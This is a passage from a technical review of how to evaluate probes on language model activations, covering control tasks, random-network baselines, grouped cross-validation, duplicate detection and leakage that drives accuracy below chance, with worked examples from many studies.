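Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe can learn a control task, because the labels are random. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by replacing all the weights of the language model GPT-2 with random ones. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it would have stayed the same. Instead, it fell from 48.75% to 35.76% for logistic regression and from 69.58% to 45.71% for a probe with a hidden layer. For their own method, which trains a prefix to the model's input instead of a separate classifier, it fell from 74.48% to 7.66%, close to the 6.58% achieved by always guessing the most common label.

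The network stores word identity but not the random labels, so the probe must use word identity to look up a label. Control accuracy therefore measures how easily a particular probe can recover word identity from particular activations.

Hewitt and Liang's own results are consistent with this. The linear probe's control accuracy was 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second, while its accuracy on real parts of speech was 97.2% and 96.6%. The first layer's slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy may only reflect that words are easier to identify from it. Control accuracy was highest, at 75.7%, on an untrained network, which seems to contradict the GPT-2 result. The results probably differ because the two teams randomised different parts of the network. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, so word identity entered the network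 in a usable form. Li and colleagues also randomised the word vectors.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

An untrained network can also serve as a baseline on the real task. The researcher trains one probe on the trained network and another on a copy with random weights. If both do equally well, the probe's success is no evidence that training taught the network the property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that random guessing is a weaker baseline because some of the structure a probe finds is already in the input. It uses 100 copies of BERT that keep the original word vectors but have random weights in the transformer layers.

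Many copies are necessary because random networks differ. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which applies probes to models of brain recordings, scores from two random copies of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. A small advantage over one random copy could therefore easily be due to chance.

Repeated items can distort this comparison, because an untrained network may preserve enough of a word's identity for a probe to memorise its label. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 test sets for edge probing, in which a probe receives the activations of one or two stretches of text and predicts a label, such as the type of a named entity or the grammatical relation between two words. They counted the items that a lookup rule could solve because the same text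 occurred in training with a single label. These made up 89.73% of the items for parts of speech in English web text and 86.87% for named entities in news, but only 3.35% for a set of relations between nouns.

They trained the probes as usual and then removed every item from the test set that the lookup rule could solve. On parts of speech in web text, a linear probe on BERT fell from about 94% to 80%, while the same probe on a randomly initialised BERT fell from about 63% to 26%. The gap between the trained and untrained networks grew from 31 points to 54. For named entities, it grew from 14 points to 34. The untrained network lost more in 11 of the 17 datasets, and in four of the other six there was little to remove. In predicting whether two words are grammatically linked, the trained network's advantage with a linear probe shrank from under three points to about one.

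The comparison on the full test sets therefore hid much of what training contributed. However, the gap on the remaining items probably overstates that contribution for ordinary text. Those items are words that never occurred in training or had several labels there, and a probe that mostly memorises is bound to do badly on them.

The same uncertainty arises in chemistry, where *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probes a network that designs molecules. Probes predicted drug-likeness almost as well from an untrained network (a score of 0.581) as from the trained one (0.586). That comparison used a random split, in which test molecules can share their core structure with training molecules. The study did not test the untrained network on its stricter split by core structure, where the gap might be larger.

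### Selectivity in African languages

In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a part-of-speech control task for six African languages and applied it to seven language models. Their probe had one hidden layer of 50 units. At each model's best layer, selectivity ranged from −0.8 to 7.6 points for Igbo and from 30.9 to 43.1 for isiXhosa.

Comparisons within a language are informative because all models are tested on the same words. A version of XLM-R adapted to isiXhosa and closely related languages scored 43.1 points on isiXhosa, compared with 38.2 for the unadapted model of the same size. This suggests that the adaptation improved how the model represents isiXhosa grammar.

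Comparisons between languages are less clear. Aduah and Meyer attribute the low values for Igbo to the scarcity of related languages in the models' training data. But AfriBERTa, which was trained without any isiXhosa, had a selectivity of 30.9 on isiXhosa, higher than any model's on the other five languages. The lookup-table formula suggests another explanation. IsiXhosa builds long words out of many parts, so a test set probably contains many forms that never occurred in training. That would lower control accuracy and raise selectivity, regardless of what the model encodes.

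For named entities and news topics, Aduah and Meyer used untrained networks instead. An entity can span several words, and a news topic belongs to a whole article, so random labels for single words fit neither task.

### Controls for responses, entities and templates

The method does carry over to other kinds of group. In the example of 50 responses with 200 tokens each, the researcher would proceed as follows:

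1. Keep the activations, the split and the probe's settings exactly as they were for the real task.
2. Shuffle the 50 correctness labels among the responses, and give every token the new label of its response.
3. Retrain the probe and score it on the held-out tokens against the new labels.
4. Repeat this with many shuffles and average the results, because a single shuffle of 50 labels can resemble the real labels by chance.

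If the split divides tokens at random, control accuracy measures how well a probe can do by recognising responses. Control accuracy should be close to chance if the split keeps each response whole, because the probe is not trained on the random labels of the test responses. A clearly higher accuracy then points to an error in the split.

A control is most useful for a grouping whose members can fall in both the training and test data. For example, a researcher may hold out whole responses even though several responses concern the same city. Giving each city one random label would show how much the probe could gain from recognising cities. The same control works for templates, the fixed sentence patterns that researchers fill with different names or facts.

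Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this for positions in a text. They copied single activations from a model's written reasoning into a run where the same model had to answer immediately, then trained a probe to predict from each activation whether the copy would lead to the right answer. They kept all activations from one question in the same fold. But the same token positions occur in the reasoning for different questions, and copies from earlier positions led to the right answer more often, so the probe could still have improved its predictions by recognising the position.

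One of their controls gave each position a single random label. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.615 on this control and 0.836 on the real labels. Another control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. This preserved each position's success rate but broke the link between labels and individual activations. The AUROC was 0.552, so differences in success rate between positions could explain only a small part of the real result.

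Shuffling within groups also suits entities with mixed labels. If a dataset contains both true and false statements about each city, a single random label per city would exaggerate the benefit of recognising cities. Shuffling the labels within each city, separately in the training and test data, keeps the city's share of true statements and shows what a probe could achieve from that share alone. Shuffling within groups is useless when all members of a group have the same label, as in the example of 50 responses, because it changes nothing.

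Labels can also follow a pattern within each group. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps complete label sequences between texts, which preserves the order of labels within each sequence, and trains control probes on the swapped labels. On a task with two equally common labels, control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes were almost perfect.

A probe cannot benefit from memorising a group's label if the group has only one member. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns a random answer letter to each question in a multiple-choice benchmark for models that process images and text, and reports selectivity above 25 points. If each question supplies one activation to the probe, as appears to be the case, the control can only reproduce chance accuracy and would not reveal whether similar questions had helped the probe.

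Even a well-built control does not give the accuracy on new groups. In the toy model with a real signal, 50 groups and a random split, the probe scores over 99% on both the real and the control labels, so selectivity is close to zero, although accuracy on new groups is about 65%. With 5,000 groups, selectivity is about 25 points (85% minus 60%), while accuracy on new groups is 33 points above chance. Subtracting control accuracy fails because the contributions of the signal and group recognition are not additive. High control accuracy is a warning that a probe could have succeeded by recognising groups, but measuring its accuracy without that help requires test data from new groups.

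## Shared questions, entities and duplicates, and splitting by group

Cross-validation tests a probe on new groups if it holds out whole groups instead of single rows. In the example of 50 responses with 200 tokens each, every round trains on the 8,000 tokens from 40 responses and tests on the 2,000 tokens from the other ten. The training and test sets are the same size as in a random split of rows, but no response has tokens in both.

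### The procedure

Grouped cross-validation works as follows:

1. Give every row a group identifier, such as the number of its response or question.
2. Deal whole groups into k folds. To keep the classes balanced, start with the groups whose labels are most lopsided, and put each group in the fold where it leaves the class shares most even.
3. Set one fold aside. Use only the other folds to compute the scaling (the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate), choose the layer and the strength of regularisation, and train the probe.
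4. Apply the same scaling and the trained probe to the fold that was set aside, and score the predictions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every fold has been the test set once.
6. Count the identifiers that occur on both sides of any split. The count must be zero.

Class balance matters because a fold may hold only a few groups. If 5 of the 50 responses are wrong and the researcher assigns responses to five folds at random, a given fold has a 31% chance of containing no wrong response. AUROC is then undefined for that fold because there is no pair of correct and wrong responses to rank. The researcher can avoid this by placing one wrong response in each fold. In scikit-learn, GroupKFold keeps each group within a single fold, and StratifiedGroupKFold also balances the classes.

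Class imbalance between folds can distort a measurement of leakage. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security filter for language models, estimates leakage from the gap between a balanced random split and a grouped split. An earlier version used GroupKFold for the grouped split, so the gap reflected both leakage and class imbalance. Switching to StratifiedGroupKFold removed the imbalance.

The choices in step 3 usually need a second, inner round of cross-validation, which should also keep groups whole. If the researcher chose a layer by randomly splitting the tokens of the 40 training responses, they might pick the layer where responses are easiest to recognise. The final score would still fairly estimate the probe's performance on new responses, but the probe would be badly chosen. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tests whether a model's hidden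 states can be used to predict that its reasoning will succeed. The study compresses the activations into fewer dimensions before training the probe, and selects the number of dimensions and the regularisation strength by cross-validation grouped by question, without using the test questions.

A researcher can also fix the layer in advance. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) trained linear probes at two-thirds of each model's depth to detect wrong answers to questions about company filings. In a later sweep over all layers, this layer was the best for two of the three models. For the third, another layer would have raised the AUROC by only 0.013.

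Choosing the layer by its score on the test folds inflates that score, because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) selected layers this way. Its AUROCs were above 0.99, so luck can have added little to them, but it could noticeably raise the score of a probe with an AUROC of 0.6.

A two-stage analysis can leak test labels into training even when no identifier appears on both sides of the split. Wang trained a second model on the probe's scores and measures of the language model's confidence. The scores used for that training came from an inner cross-validation loop that excluded the test fold. Kirin acknowledges that one of the study's two-stage analyses lacks this protection, because the training rows were scored by probes trained with labels from the test fold.

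### Which unit to hold out

Tokens belong to responses, responses to questions, and questions often to an entity such as a person or a document. When levels nest like this, holding out a unit at one level also holds out everything inside it. Grouping by question keeps all responses to a question and their tokens together, but it can still put one question about a person in the training set and another about the same person in the test set.

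The choice of group depends on what will be new when someone uses the probe. For this reason, *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), a study of models that predict how small drones fly, holds out whole flight recordings instead of short time windows.

A dataset with nested measurements can have far fewer independent units than measurements. In *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Song, Li and Liu (2026) estimated whether a model would reach the right answer while it was still reasoning. One experiment had 134 mathematics questions, four reasoning traces per question and about 41 measurements per trace, or nearly 22,000 measurements. Song and colleagues split the data by question and used no test question to fit probes, clusters or thresholds. For a claim about new questions, the experiment has at most 134 independent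 units.

Other studies group by entity. One of Wang's two datasets has 1,138 questions about 278 documents, and all questions about a document go into the same fold. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) groups questions about scientists by person, with 1,077 questions in 335 groups for one model.

A question can belong to more than one group, such as when it asks which of two people fits a description. To keep both people out of the training set when that question is in the test set, the researcher can link all questions that share a person and treat all directly or indirectly linked questions as one group. These groups can become very large. If a dataset puts each of 100 cities into each of ten templates, linking rows that share a city or a template puts all 1,000 rows in one group.

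The researcher can then hold out both 20 cities and two templates. Only the 4% of rows that combine a held-out city with a held-out template can serve as the test set. The training set gets the 64% with neither, and the other 32% go unused.

The best unit to hold out depends on how the probe will be used, and it isn't always the largest one. If a probe will be used on new filings from the companies it was trained on, holding out whole companies will probably understate its accuracy. Holding out only later filings from those companies would better match that use.

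### Finding hidden duplicates

A grouped split depends on correct identifiers. Kirin assembled candidate answers from public datasets and gave some mathematics items identifiers based on row numbers. These numbers repeated across subjects, so 195 items had colliding identifiers that occurred in both training and test data. A probe that chose one answer from each set of candidates was right 66.9% of the time on this split and 62.7% of the time on a split without the colliding items. The collisions may not explain the whole drop, because removing them also changed which items the probe was trained and tested on.

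Other duplicates share no identifier. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five language models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. A linear probe could tell almost perfectly which copy an activation came from. As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe told these apart almost perfectly too, which looked suspicious.

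Zolfaghari searched for activations that were identical bit for bit and checked which folds they were in. The study had averaged the activations over each text, and short or templated responses can produce averages that are nearly or exactly identical. If a test vector has a copy in the training set, a probe can label it by matching it to that copy. Zolfaghari gave each cluster of duplicates an identifier and split the data by cluster.

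This removed the leak, but the control probe still reached an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on in all five models, so the duplicates can't have been the main reason for its near-perfect scores. Zolfaghari concludes that fine-tuning leaves a strong trace in the activations, whatever the training data. The two copies in the control no longer differed in honesty, but each still had its own fine-tuning, which the probe could detect.

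The easiest way to look for duplicates is to compare texts after removing differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation. This comparison should use the text the model received. An earlier version of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* cut long conversations off at 384 tokens, which removed the end, where the two replies in a pair differ. As a result, 649 of 8,000 test pairs consisted of two identical inputs, although only 34 had identical texts before truncation.

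Comparing activations catches some duplicates that comparing texts misses, but requiring exact equality is too strict. Rounding can depend on which texts are in the same batch, so the same text may give slightly different activations in two runs. A similarity threshold, such as a cosine very close to 1, allows for this. Token-level data also need a check for shared openings. In a model that processes text from left to right, texts with the same opening have the same activations throughout it, apart from rounding. If the rows include tokens from a shared instruction, the dataset contains one copy of those tokens' activations per text.

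To group near-duplicates, such as lightly reworded prompts, the researcher needs a measure of similarity and a cutoff. Rows whose similarity exceeds the cutoff are clustered, and each cluster is treated as a group. In *Refnd* (2026), which used biological sequences, clustering with a standard tool lowered the correlation between predicted and true values from 0.599 to 0.553 for a linear model and from 0.664 to 0.575 for a small neural network. But the tool did not fully enforce the cutoff, so some leakage may have remained.

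*Refnd* also sorts the test cases of a random split by their similarity to the nearest training case. The same check works for probes. If accuracy is high only for test rows that closely resemble a training row, the probe may be relying on near-duplicates. But rows that resemble the training data can be easier for other reasons, so this check can't prove leakage.

### How much the split has mattered

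The table compares the two kinds of split in studies that tried both. The first row gives accuracy and the others AUROC.

| Study | Classifier | Kept together | Row-level split | Grouped split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* | Linear | Pair of replies | 84.5% | 61.5% | 23 points |
| Tong and colleagues, questions with known facts | Small neural network | Person | 0.904 | 0.730 | 0.174 |
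| Tong and colleagues, all questions | Small neural network | Person | 0.810 | 0.646 | 0.164 |
| Tong and colleagues, own detector, known facts | Linear, 127 inputs | Person | 0.917 | 0.908 | 0.009 |
| Tong and colleagues, own detector, all questions | Linear, 127 inputs | Person | 0.819 | 0.794 | 0.025 |
| Wang | Linear | Document | not given | 0.73–0.75 | up to 0.03 |
| Zolfaghari | Linear | Question | not given | not given | mostly below 0.007, at most 0.019 |
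| Goel and colleagues | Linear | Arithmetic problem | 0.991–0.997 | 0.992–0.998 | at most 0.003 in either direction |

Tong and colleagues used ScientistQA, a dataset in which a language model must decide which of two scientists fits a description. They tested a detector that reads the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and predicts whether the model's answer is right, using both the full set of questions and a smaller set. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) explains that, for questions in the smaller set, a separate check had verified that the model knew the facts about both candidates. Grouping by person removed 53% of the detector's apparent advantage over chance on the full set and 43% on the smaller set.

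Leakage probably explains most of this gap, but a difference in evaluation may also contribute. The grouped figures pool predictions from all five folds of a cross-validation, while the ungrouped figures are averages over six separate held-out test sets. Pooling can lower the AUROC a little because the five separately trained detectors do not score on exactly the same scale.

The reported numbers are also inconsistent. Tong and colleagues give grouped values of 0.730 and 0.646 in their text, but 0.765 and 0.626 in their table, which would make the gaps about 14 and 18 points. The table also shows gaps of 15 to 22 points for two other language models, although they write that they did not complete the comparison for those models.

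The detector is a small neural network, so a linear probe might show a different gap. It is modelled on *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), in which linear probes and small networks differed by at most 0.01 AUROC across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That suggests a linear probe would show a similar gap, but the two classifiers may not benefit equally from repeated people. In *Refnd*, clustering reduced the neural network's performance about twice as much as the linear model's.

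In principle, a linear probe can exploit groups as small as these. ScientistQA has about three questions per person, whereas the toy model of group recognition assumed large groups. If each of G groups has n training members, the same derivation gives

accuracy on unseen members ≈ Φ(ρ√d / √(G(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n))).

For 335 people with two training questions each and ρ = 0.2, the result is about 82% with the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B and about 56% with an effective dimension of 100. Both figures assume that all questions about a person have the same label, which is the worst case. In practice, the model will get some questions about a person right and others wrong.

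The performance of Tong and colleagues' own detector, a logistic regression with 127 inputs, changed far less between the splits. Of the inputs, 47 describe how strongly the model favours each candidate and how that changes when words are removed from the question. The other 80 are compressed activations. With so few inputs, the detector has less capacity to recognise 335 people, and the effects of removing words are probably less specific to a person than raw activations are.

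The largest drop in the table comes from Kirin's correction of earlier results in a preference study of a looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token. The mirror-image rows in version 1 leaked completely because the probe has no intercept, so reversing the sign of its input exactly reverses the sign of its score. A probe that had learned one row of a pair therefore also classified the other correctly.

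Version 2 split the data by pair and reported 56.5% for a probe that read all four passes through the layers. That figure was too low, because truncation had made many pairs identical and the scoring counted each of them as an error. After version 3 fixed this, the same probe scored 60.6%, and a probe on the last pass alone scored 61.5%. The last figure is the most comparable to version 1's 84.5%, but leakage may not explain the whole 23-point gap, because the 84.5% came from only 1,000 examples and no record remains of how version 1 truncated its inputs.

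Kirin had argued that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies, because a probe on single replies did far worse than a probe on differences between replies. But the single-reply probe scored below chance because of leakage between rows with opposite labels. With the corrected split by pair, the two probes picked the preferred reply in 60.8% and 61.5% of pairs, and Kirin withdrew the argument.

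Wang's gap of up to 0.03 is smaller, probably because questions about the same document often have different labels. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly for half of the documents and 60% for the other half. A detector based only on which half a document belonged to would have an AUROC of 0.62. A real probe would have to learn this from about three other questions per document, and the information would add less if the probe already detected wrong answers by other means.

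### When the two splits agree

Goel and colleagues gave language models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. They then trained a linear probe to detect from the activations whether the context contained such an error. Ordinary folds could put versions of the same problem in both the training and test data, so the researchers repeated the analysis with all versions of each problem in one fold. This barely changed the AUROC, with differences between −0.003 and +0.003 across five models.

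This is because each problem appears once with a correct earlier answer and twice with a wrong one, so every group has the same mix of labels. Identifying the problem therefore doesn't help a probe predict whether a particular version contains an error. Zolfaghari's main experiment was also balanced, with one correct and one wrong answer from each question. Grouping by question there lowered the AUROC by less than 0.007 for most models and by at most 0.019.

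The grouped AUROC is at least 0.992, so leakage could have added at most 0.008. The grouped score is therefore stronger evidence than the agreement between the splits, because it shows that the probe works on problems absent from its training data.

The wrong answers were of five types: off by one, ten times too large, in the wrong unit, the result of a wrong operation, or based on the wrong percentage. Even with grouping by problem, every type occurs in every fold, so a probe could have learned a separate sign for each type without learning any general sign of an error. Goel and colleagues therefore trained the probe on four types and tested it on the fifth. The AUROC was above 0.91 for every model and every held-out type, and the averages for the five models ranged from 0.968 to 0.996. The probe perfectly detected wrong units and answers ten times too large, even when that type was held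 out.

This is good evidence that the probe detects something the types have in common. It does not rule out every shared source of dependence, because the 500 problems came from only 12 templates, and the same templates appear in all folds.

These cases suggest when a grouped split should make little difference. Recognising groups does not help a probe if every group has the same mix of labels. It helps less if the probe has few inputs, or if there are so many groups that their directions interfere with each other. If each group has only one member, grouped and random splits are the same procedure, so their agreement is uninformative, as *Gate AI* notes. Even small groups can cause leakage. In five-fold cross-validation with a random split, a row from a group of two has about an 80% chance of having its partner in the training set, and a row from a group of four has about a 99% chance of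 having at least one of its partners there.

Before computing any activations, a researcher can try to predict each test row's label from the average label of its group in the training set. If these predictions are much better than chance, the probe could raise its score by recognising groups, so a random split is risky. If they are near chance, leakage through shared labels should be small. Scores well below chance are also a warning, because they mean related rows tend to have opposite labels.

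### Costs, and keeping one row per group

A grouped split leaves fewer independent units in each test fold. In the running example, a fold has only ten responses. If the probe gets each response either entirely right or entirely wrong and its true accuracy is 70%, the score of a single fold has a standard error of 14.5 points, so large differences between folds are normal. Repeating the procedure with different assignments of groups to folds, as Tong and colleagues did three times, averages out the variation caused by the assignment. It does not add people or questions, so error bars still have to reflect the number of groups.

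Each training set also lacks some groups. The probe learns from 40 responses instead of 50, so it scores slightly lower than a probe trained on all 50 would. This matters most when there are few groups.

The probe can still learn the peculiarities of its training groups, as in the toy model. Long responses make this worse, because a response of 1,000 tokens has ten times the influence of one with 100. Weighting each row by one divided by the size of its group corrects the imbalance, but the probe is still trained on only 50 responses.

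A simpler alternative is to keep one row per group, such as one random token from each response or the average over its tokens. If the responses are otherwise unrelated, ordinary cross-validation and textbook standard errors then work. How much accuracy the probe loses depends on the number of groups. In the toy model, training on one token from each response lowers accuracy on new tokens from 65% to 57% with 50 responses, but only from 83% to 81% with 5,000. Collecting more questions and keeping one token from each is therefore often a good use of computing time.

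Averaging a response's token activations keeps more information than picking one token. With 50 responses, a probe trained and tested on averages scores about 79% in the toy model, because noise that differs between tokens cancels out. Real tokens share much of their noise, so the gain would be smaller. This score also measures whether the label can be predicted from a whole response rather than from a single token.

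Using one row per response does not remove dependence at higher levels, such as between questions about the same document. Wang's probes used one averaged activation vector per answer, but the questions still had to be grouped by document. Averaging also produced some of the identical vectors in Zolfaghari's study.

Discarding related rows can also rule out a useful comparison. Kirin sampled several answers to each logic question and trained a probe to predict from the first 48 tokens whether an answer would be correct. The AUROC on new questions was 0.758, but the probe might have been detecting question difficulty, which a grouped split does not prevent. On a second set of questions, simple features of the question combined with the model's confidence predicted success about as well as the hidden states did. Kirin therefore compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, which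 holds difficulty constant but requires more than one answer per question. The probe gave the correct answer the higher score 74% of the time.

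## Paired examples and accuracy below chance

Leakage raises a probe's score when related rows share a label, but lowers it when they have opposite labels, sometimes far below the 50% expected from guessing. This can happen when a dataset contains two nearly identical versions of each item with opposite labels. It can also happen when a dataset has equal numbers of each label, because holding out rows with one label leaves more of the other in the training data.

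### Two versions with opposite labels

NQ-Swap is a set of questions, each with an original passage and a conflict version in which another name or date of the same kind replaces the answer. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen trained a logistic regression to distinguish original from conflict versions using 852 activations (426 pairs) from the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

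Suppose a random split of rows puts the conflict version of a question in the training set and the original in the test set. The probe learns to associate that question's features with conflict. The original has almost the same features, so the probe wrongly labels it a conflict too. Held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4% under a row-level split and 56% when Yen kept both versions of each question on the same side of the split.

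The best layer reached about 88% with pairs kept together. Extending the toy model of group recognition to pairs suggests why leakage does much more damage where the real signal is weak. Let the two versions of an item share a centre, which accounts for a share ρ of the variance, and let them differ on average by 2a along one direction. If both versions are in training, their shared centre cancels out of the difference-of-means probe. If only one is, the centre remains in the weight vector with that version's sign, and it contributes about −ρd to the correct score of the version in the test set. With G pairs and 80% of the 2G rows in training, the real signal contributes 1.6Ga². Test rows with a partner in training therefore score below chance when

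ρd > 1.6Ga².

This example uses 426 pairs, ρ = 0.9 and an effective dimension of 300, values chosen to roughly match the scores at layer 8. A layer with a true accuracy of 56% on new pairs scores about 26% under the row-level split, and a layer with a true accuracy of 88% scores about 81%. Pair leakage can therefore lower a score by several points and still leave it well above 50%.

This also makes the leaky score unreliable for choosing a layer. The score falls when a layer encodes the question strongly, even though strong encoding doesn't reduce accuracy on new questions. Yen's earlier procedure selected layer 20 using held-out accuracy on the row-level split. The study then applied the probe to claims that a model had extracted from biographies containing a deliberately altered year. At layer 20, the probe barely distinguished claims that restored the true year from claims that copied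 the altered one (AUROC 0.63). At layer 28, it reached 0.98, although random directions often score highly on this comparison too.

But leakage was probably not the main reason for the poor choice of layer. With pairs kept together, accuracy on NQ-Swap was still higher at layer 20 (88%) than at layer 28 (82%), so choosing the layer by accuracy without leakage would not have favored layer 28 either. The best layer for detecting conflicts in NQ-Swap may not be the best one for the biographies.

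A row-level split can inflate one probe's accuracy and push another's below chance. In version 1 of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, such a split inflated the accuracy of the probe on differences between replies but lowered the single-reply probe's accuracy to 21.75%. For about 74% of the test replies, the training set contained the other reply to the same conversation, which looks similar but has the opposite label. If the single-reply probe labelled 50% to 55% of the remaining test replies correctly, it must have labelled only 10% to 12% of the replies with a partner in training correctly. With pairs kept together, it labelled 54.9% of replies correctly.

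### Held-out items from a balanced set

Accuracy can also fall below chance when no two items resemble each other. Suppose a dataset has 25 correct and 25 incorrect responses, and a predictor ignores the activations and always outputs the more common label in its training data. Leave-one-out cross-validation trains on all responses but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for every response. Holding out a correct response leaves 24 correct and 25 incorrect ones for training, so the predictor outputs "incorrect". Holding out an incorrect response makes it output "correct". The predictor therefore scores 0%, although it would be right about half the time on new responses.

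Kohavi's 1995 paper *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* described this failure using measurements of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species. The majority predictor should be right a third of the time, but it scores 0%. Every fold has this score, so the standard deviation across folds is also zero and the estimate looks perfectly stable.

A strongly regularised probe behaves much like a majority predictor, because its output hardly depends on the activation. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, work out the size of the tilt. If N labels of 0 or 1 have the mean μ, removing a label y leaves a training mean of

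(Nμ − y) / (N − 1).

The mean of the training labels is lower by 1/(N − 1) when the held-out label is 1 than when it is 0. This difference is tiny in a large dataset, but AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the scores vary little for other reasons, the difference is enough to rank nearly all the positives below the negatives.

Austin and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to random features and random labels. The AUROC should have been 0.5, but leave-one-out cross-validation gave an average of 0.23. The AUROC was 0 under strong regularisation and 0.48 under the weakest they tried, so a researcher who used it to choose the regularisation strength would regularise too little. This bias arises because scores are pooled across folds whose mean training labels differ. Computing AUROC within each fold avoids the bias, but requires both labels in every fold.

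Grouping alone does not help here. Leaving out one response at a time keeps its 200 tokens together, but it still removes one label from a balanced set of 50, which leaves the training labels unbalanced.

The tilt can also occur within a topic. Suppose a dataset has ten statements about India, five true and five false, and a random split holds out two of them. The two share a label with probability 4/9. If both are true, the training set has three true and five false statements about India, so a probe that recognises only the country learns that such statements tend to be false and mislabels both. The reverse happens if both are false. If the labels differ, the training set has four of each, and the probe can only guess. Its expected accuracy is therefore 5/9 × 50%, or about 28%.

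Two labels drawn without replacement from a balanced set of N labels have a correlation of −1/(N − 1), which is −1/9 for the ten statements. A pair with opposite labels is the extreme case, with N = 2 and a correlation of −1.

Even a split that keeps pairs together can give accuracy below chance if the researcher has balanced some other variable across the whole dataset. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from brain scanning. Each of four runs presents conditions A and B once, in the order AB in two runs and BA in the other two. Suppose the measurement is 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second trial, whatever the condition. Both conditions then average 15 across the four runs. But if an AB run is the test set, A averages 16.7 in the other three runs and B averages 13.3, so the classifier learns that high values mean A. In the test run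 A is 10 and B is 20, so both predictions are wrong. The same happens in every fold, so accuracy is 0%.

A probing dataset could have the same structure if each question had a correct and an incorrect answer, with the correct one listed first in half of the questions. Holding out one question at a time would keep each pair together, but the training set would then contain more questions with the opposite order from the held-out question.

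### The XOR experiments on LLaMA-2-13B

An online discussion of a probing result in early 2024 shows how a score below chance can expose unnoticed dependence. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) tested whether a linear probe can read the XOR of two properties, which is true when exactly one of them holds. One example was whether a statement begins with "Alice:" or contains "not", but not both. Probes on LLaMA-2-13B detected such combinations almost perfectly, even though the model had no obvious use for them.

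Marks repeated the test on a copy of the model with shuffled weights to find out whether any large network would give this result by accident. Some probes on the copy scored below 50%. A commenter objected that this should not happen, because a probe that finds only noise should learn to predict the more common class. Another commenter called experiments with scores far below 50% "sketchy" and ran a separate simulation.

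Marks first suggested that the probe might have picked up chance regularities about words such as "India". If statements about India are mostly true in the training set but balanced overall, they must be mostly false in the test set. When asked whether the training and test sets were independent, Marks explained that the data consisted of 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and 1,500 negated versions. Each probe was trained on 80% of both and tested on the rest, using activations with 5,120 dimensions. Marks agreed that the split had made the training and test data dependent, and that this was enough to explain the low scores.

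With 2,400 training rows in 5,120 dimensions, a linear boundary can fit almost any labelling, including chance imbalances between true and false statements about individual countries. The negations may have added pair leakage. "Chicago is in Madagascar" and "Chicago is not in Madagascar" share a city and a country but have opposite truth values, and about 80% of the test statements had their counterpart in training. The discussion focused on the imbalance within countries, and the two effects were never measured separately.

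Marks then reran the probes on 10,000 generated inputs. Each was random text written by a LLaMA model, followed by either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed". Marks regarded this mainly as a check that scores far below 50% do not occur with a larger dataset. But the new inputs also lacked the negated pairs and the repeated countries, so the rerun doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from the larger dataset.

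### Comparing the remedies

The most direct way to prevent pair leakage is to use a grouped split that keeps the two members of each pair together. If every pair has one positive and one negative row, this also keeps the classes balanced, because holding out a pair removes one of each. In the city data, keeping each statement with its negation would also have preserved the balance of true and false statements about every country.

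When the items are not paired, the researcher can give every fold exactly the same class balance. Approximate balance is not always enough. In simulations by Austin and colleagues, holding out five rows at a time gave an AUROC of about 0.5 when one row in five was positive, but less than 0.45 when one in ten was, because a set of five rows cannot match a one-in-ten balance. Their alternative is to remove one random training row with the opposite label for each held-out row, which keeps the mean of the training labels constant. If whole responses are held out, the researcher would remove a whole response instead of a row. Neither method balances variables other than the label, so in the brain-scanning example each test set must also contain one AB run and one BA run.

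A commenter on the XOR experiments proposed drawing the training and test sets separately, with replacement, from the full dataset. The labels in one set then don't affect those in the other, but the same row can appear in both. The commenter considered this acceptable for samples of about 500 training and 100 test statements from each set of 1,500. At those sizes, a test statement has a 28% chance of also appearing in the training sample. If the rows were otherwise unrelated and had arbitrary labels, a probe that memorised its training data would score about 64%, so this method replaces a bias below chance with one above it.

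A larger dataset weakens both effects, but slowly for pairs, because every new item comes with a partner. In the toy model with no real signal, 426 pairs give about 20% accuracy under a row-level split. Ten times as many pairs give 39%, and a hundred times as many give 46%. Görgen and colleagues likewise note that more runs or more participants would not simply solve the problem in their example. Adding rows helps most when they are independent of the existing ones, as new statements about many different countries would be.

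### Interpreting a score below chance

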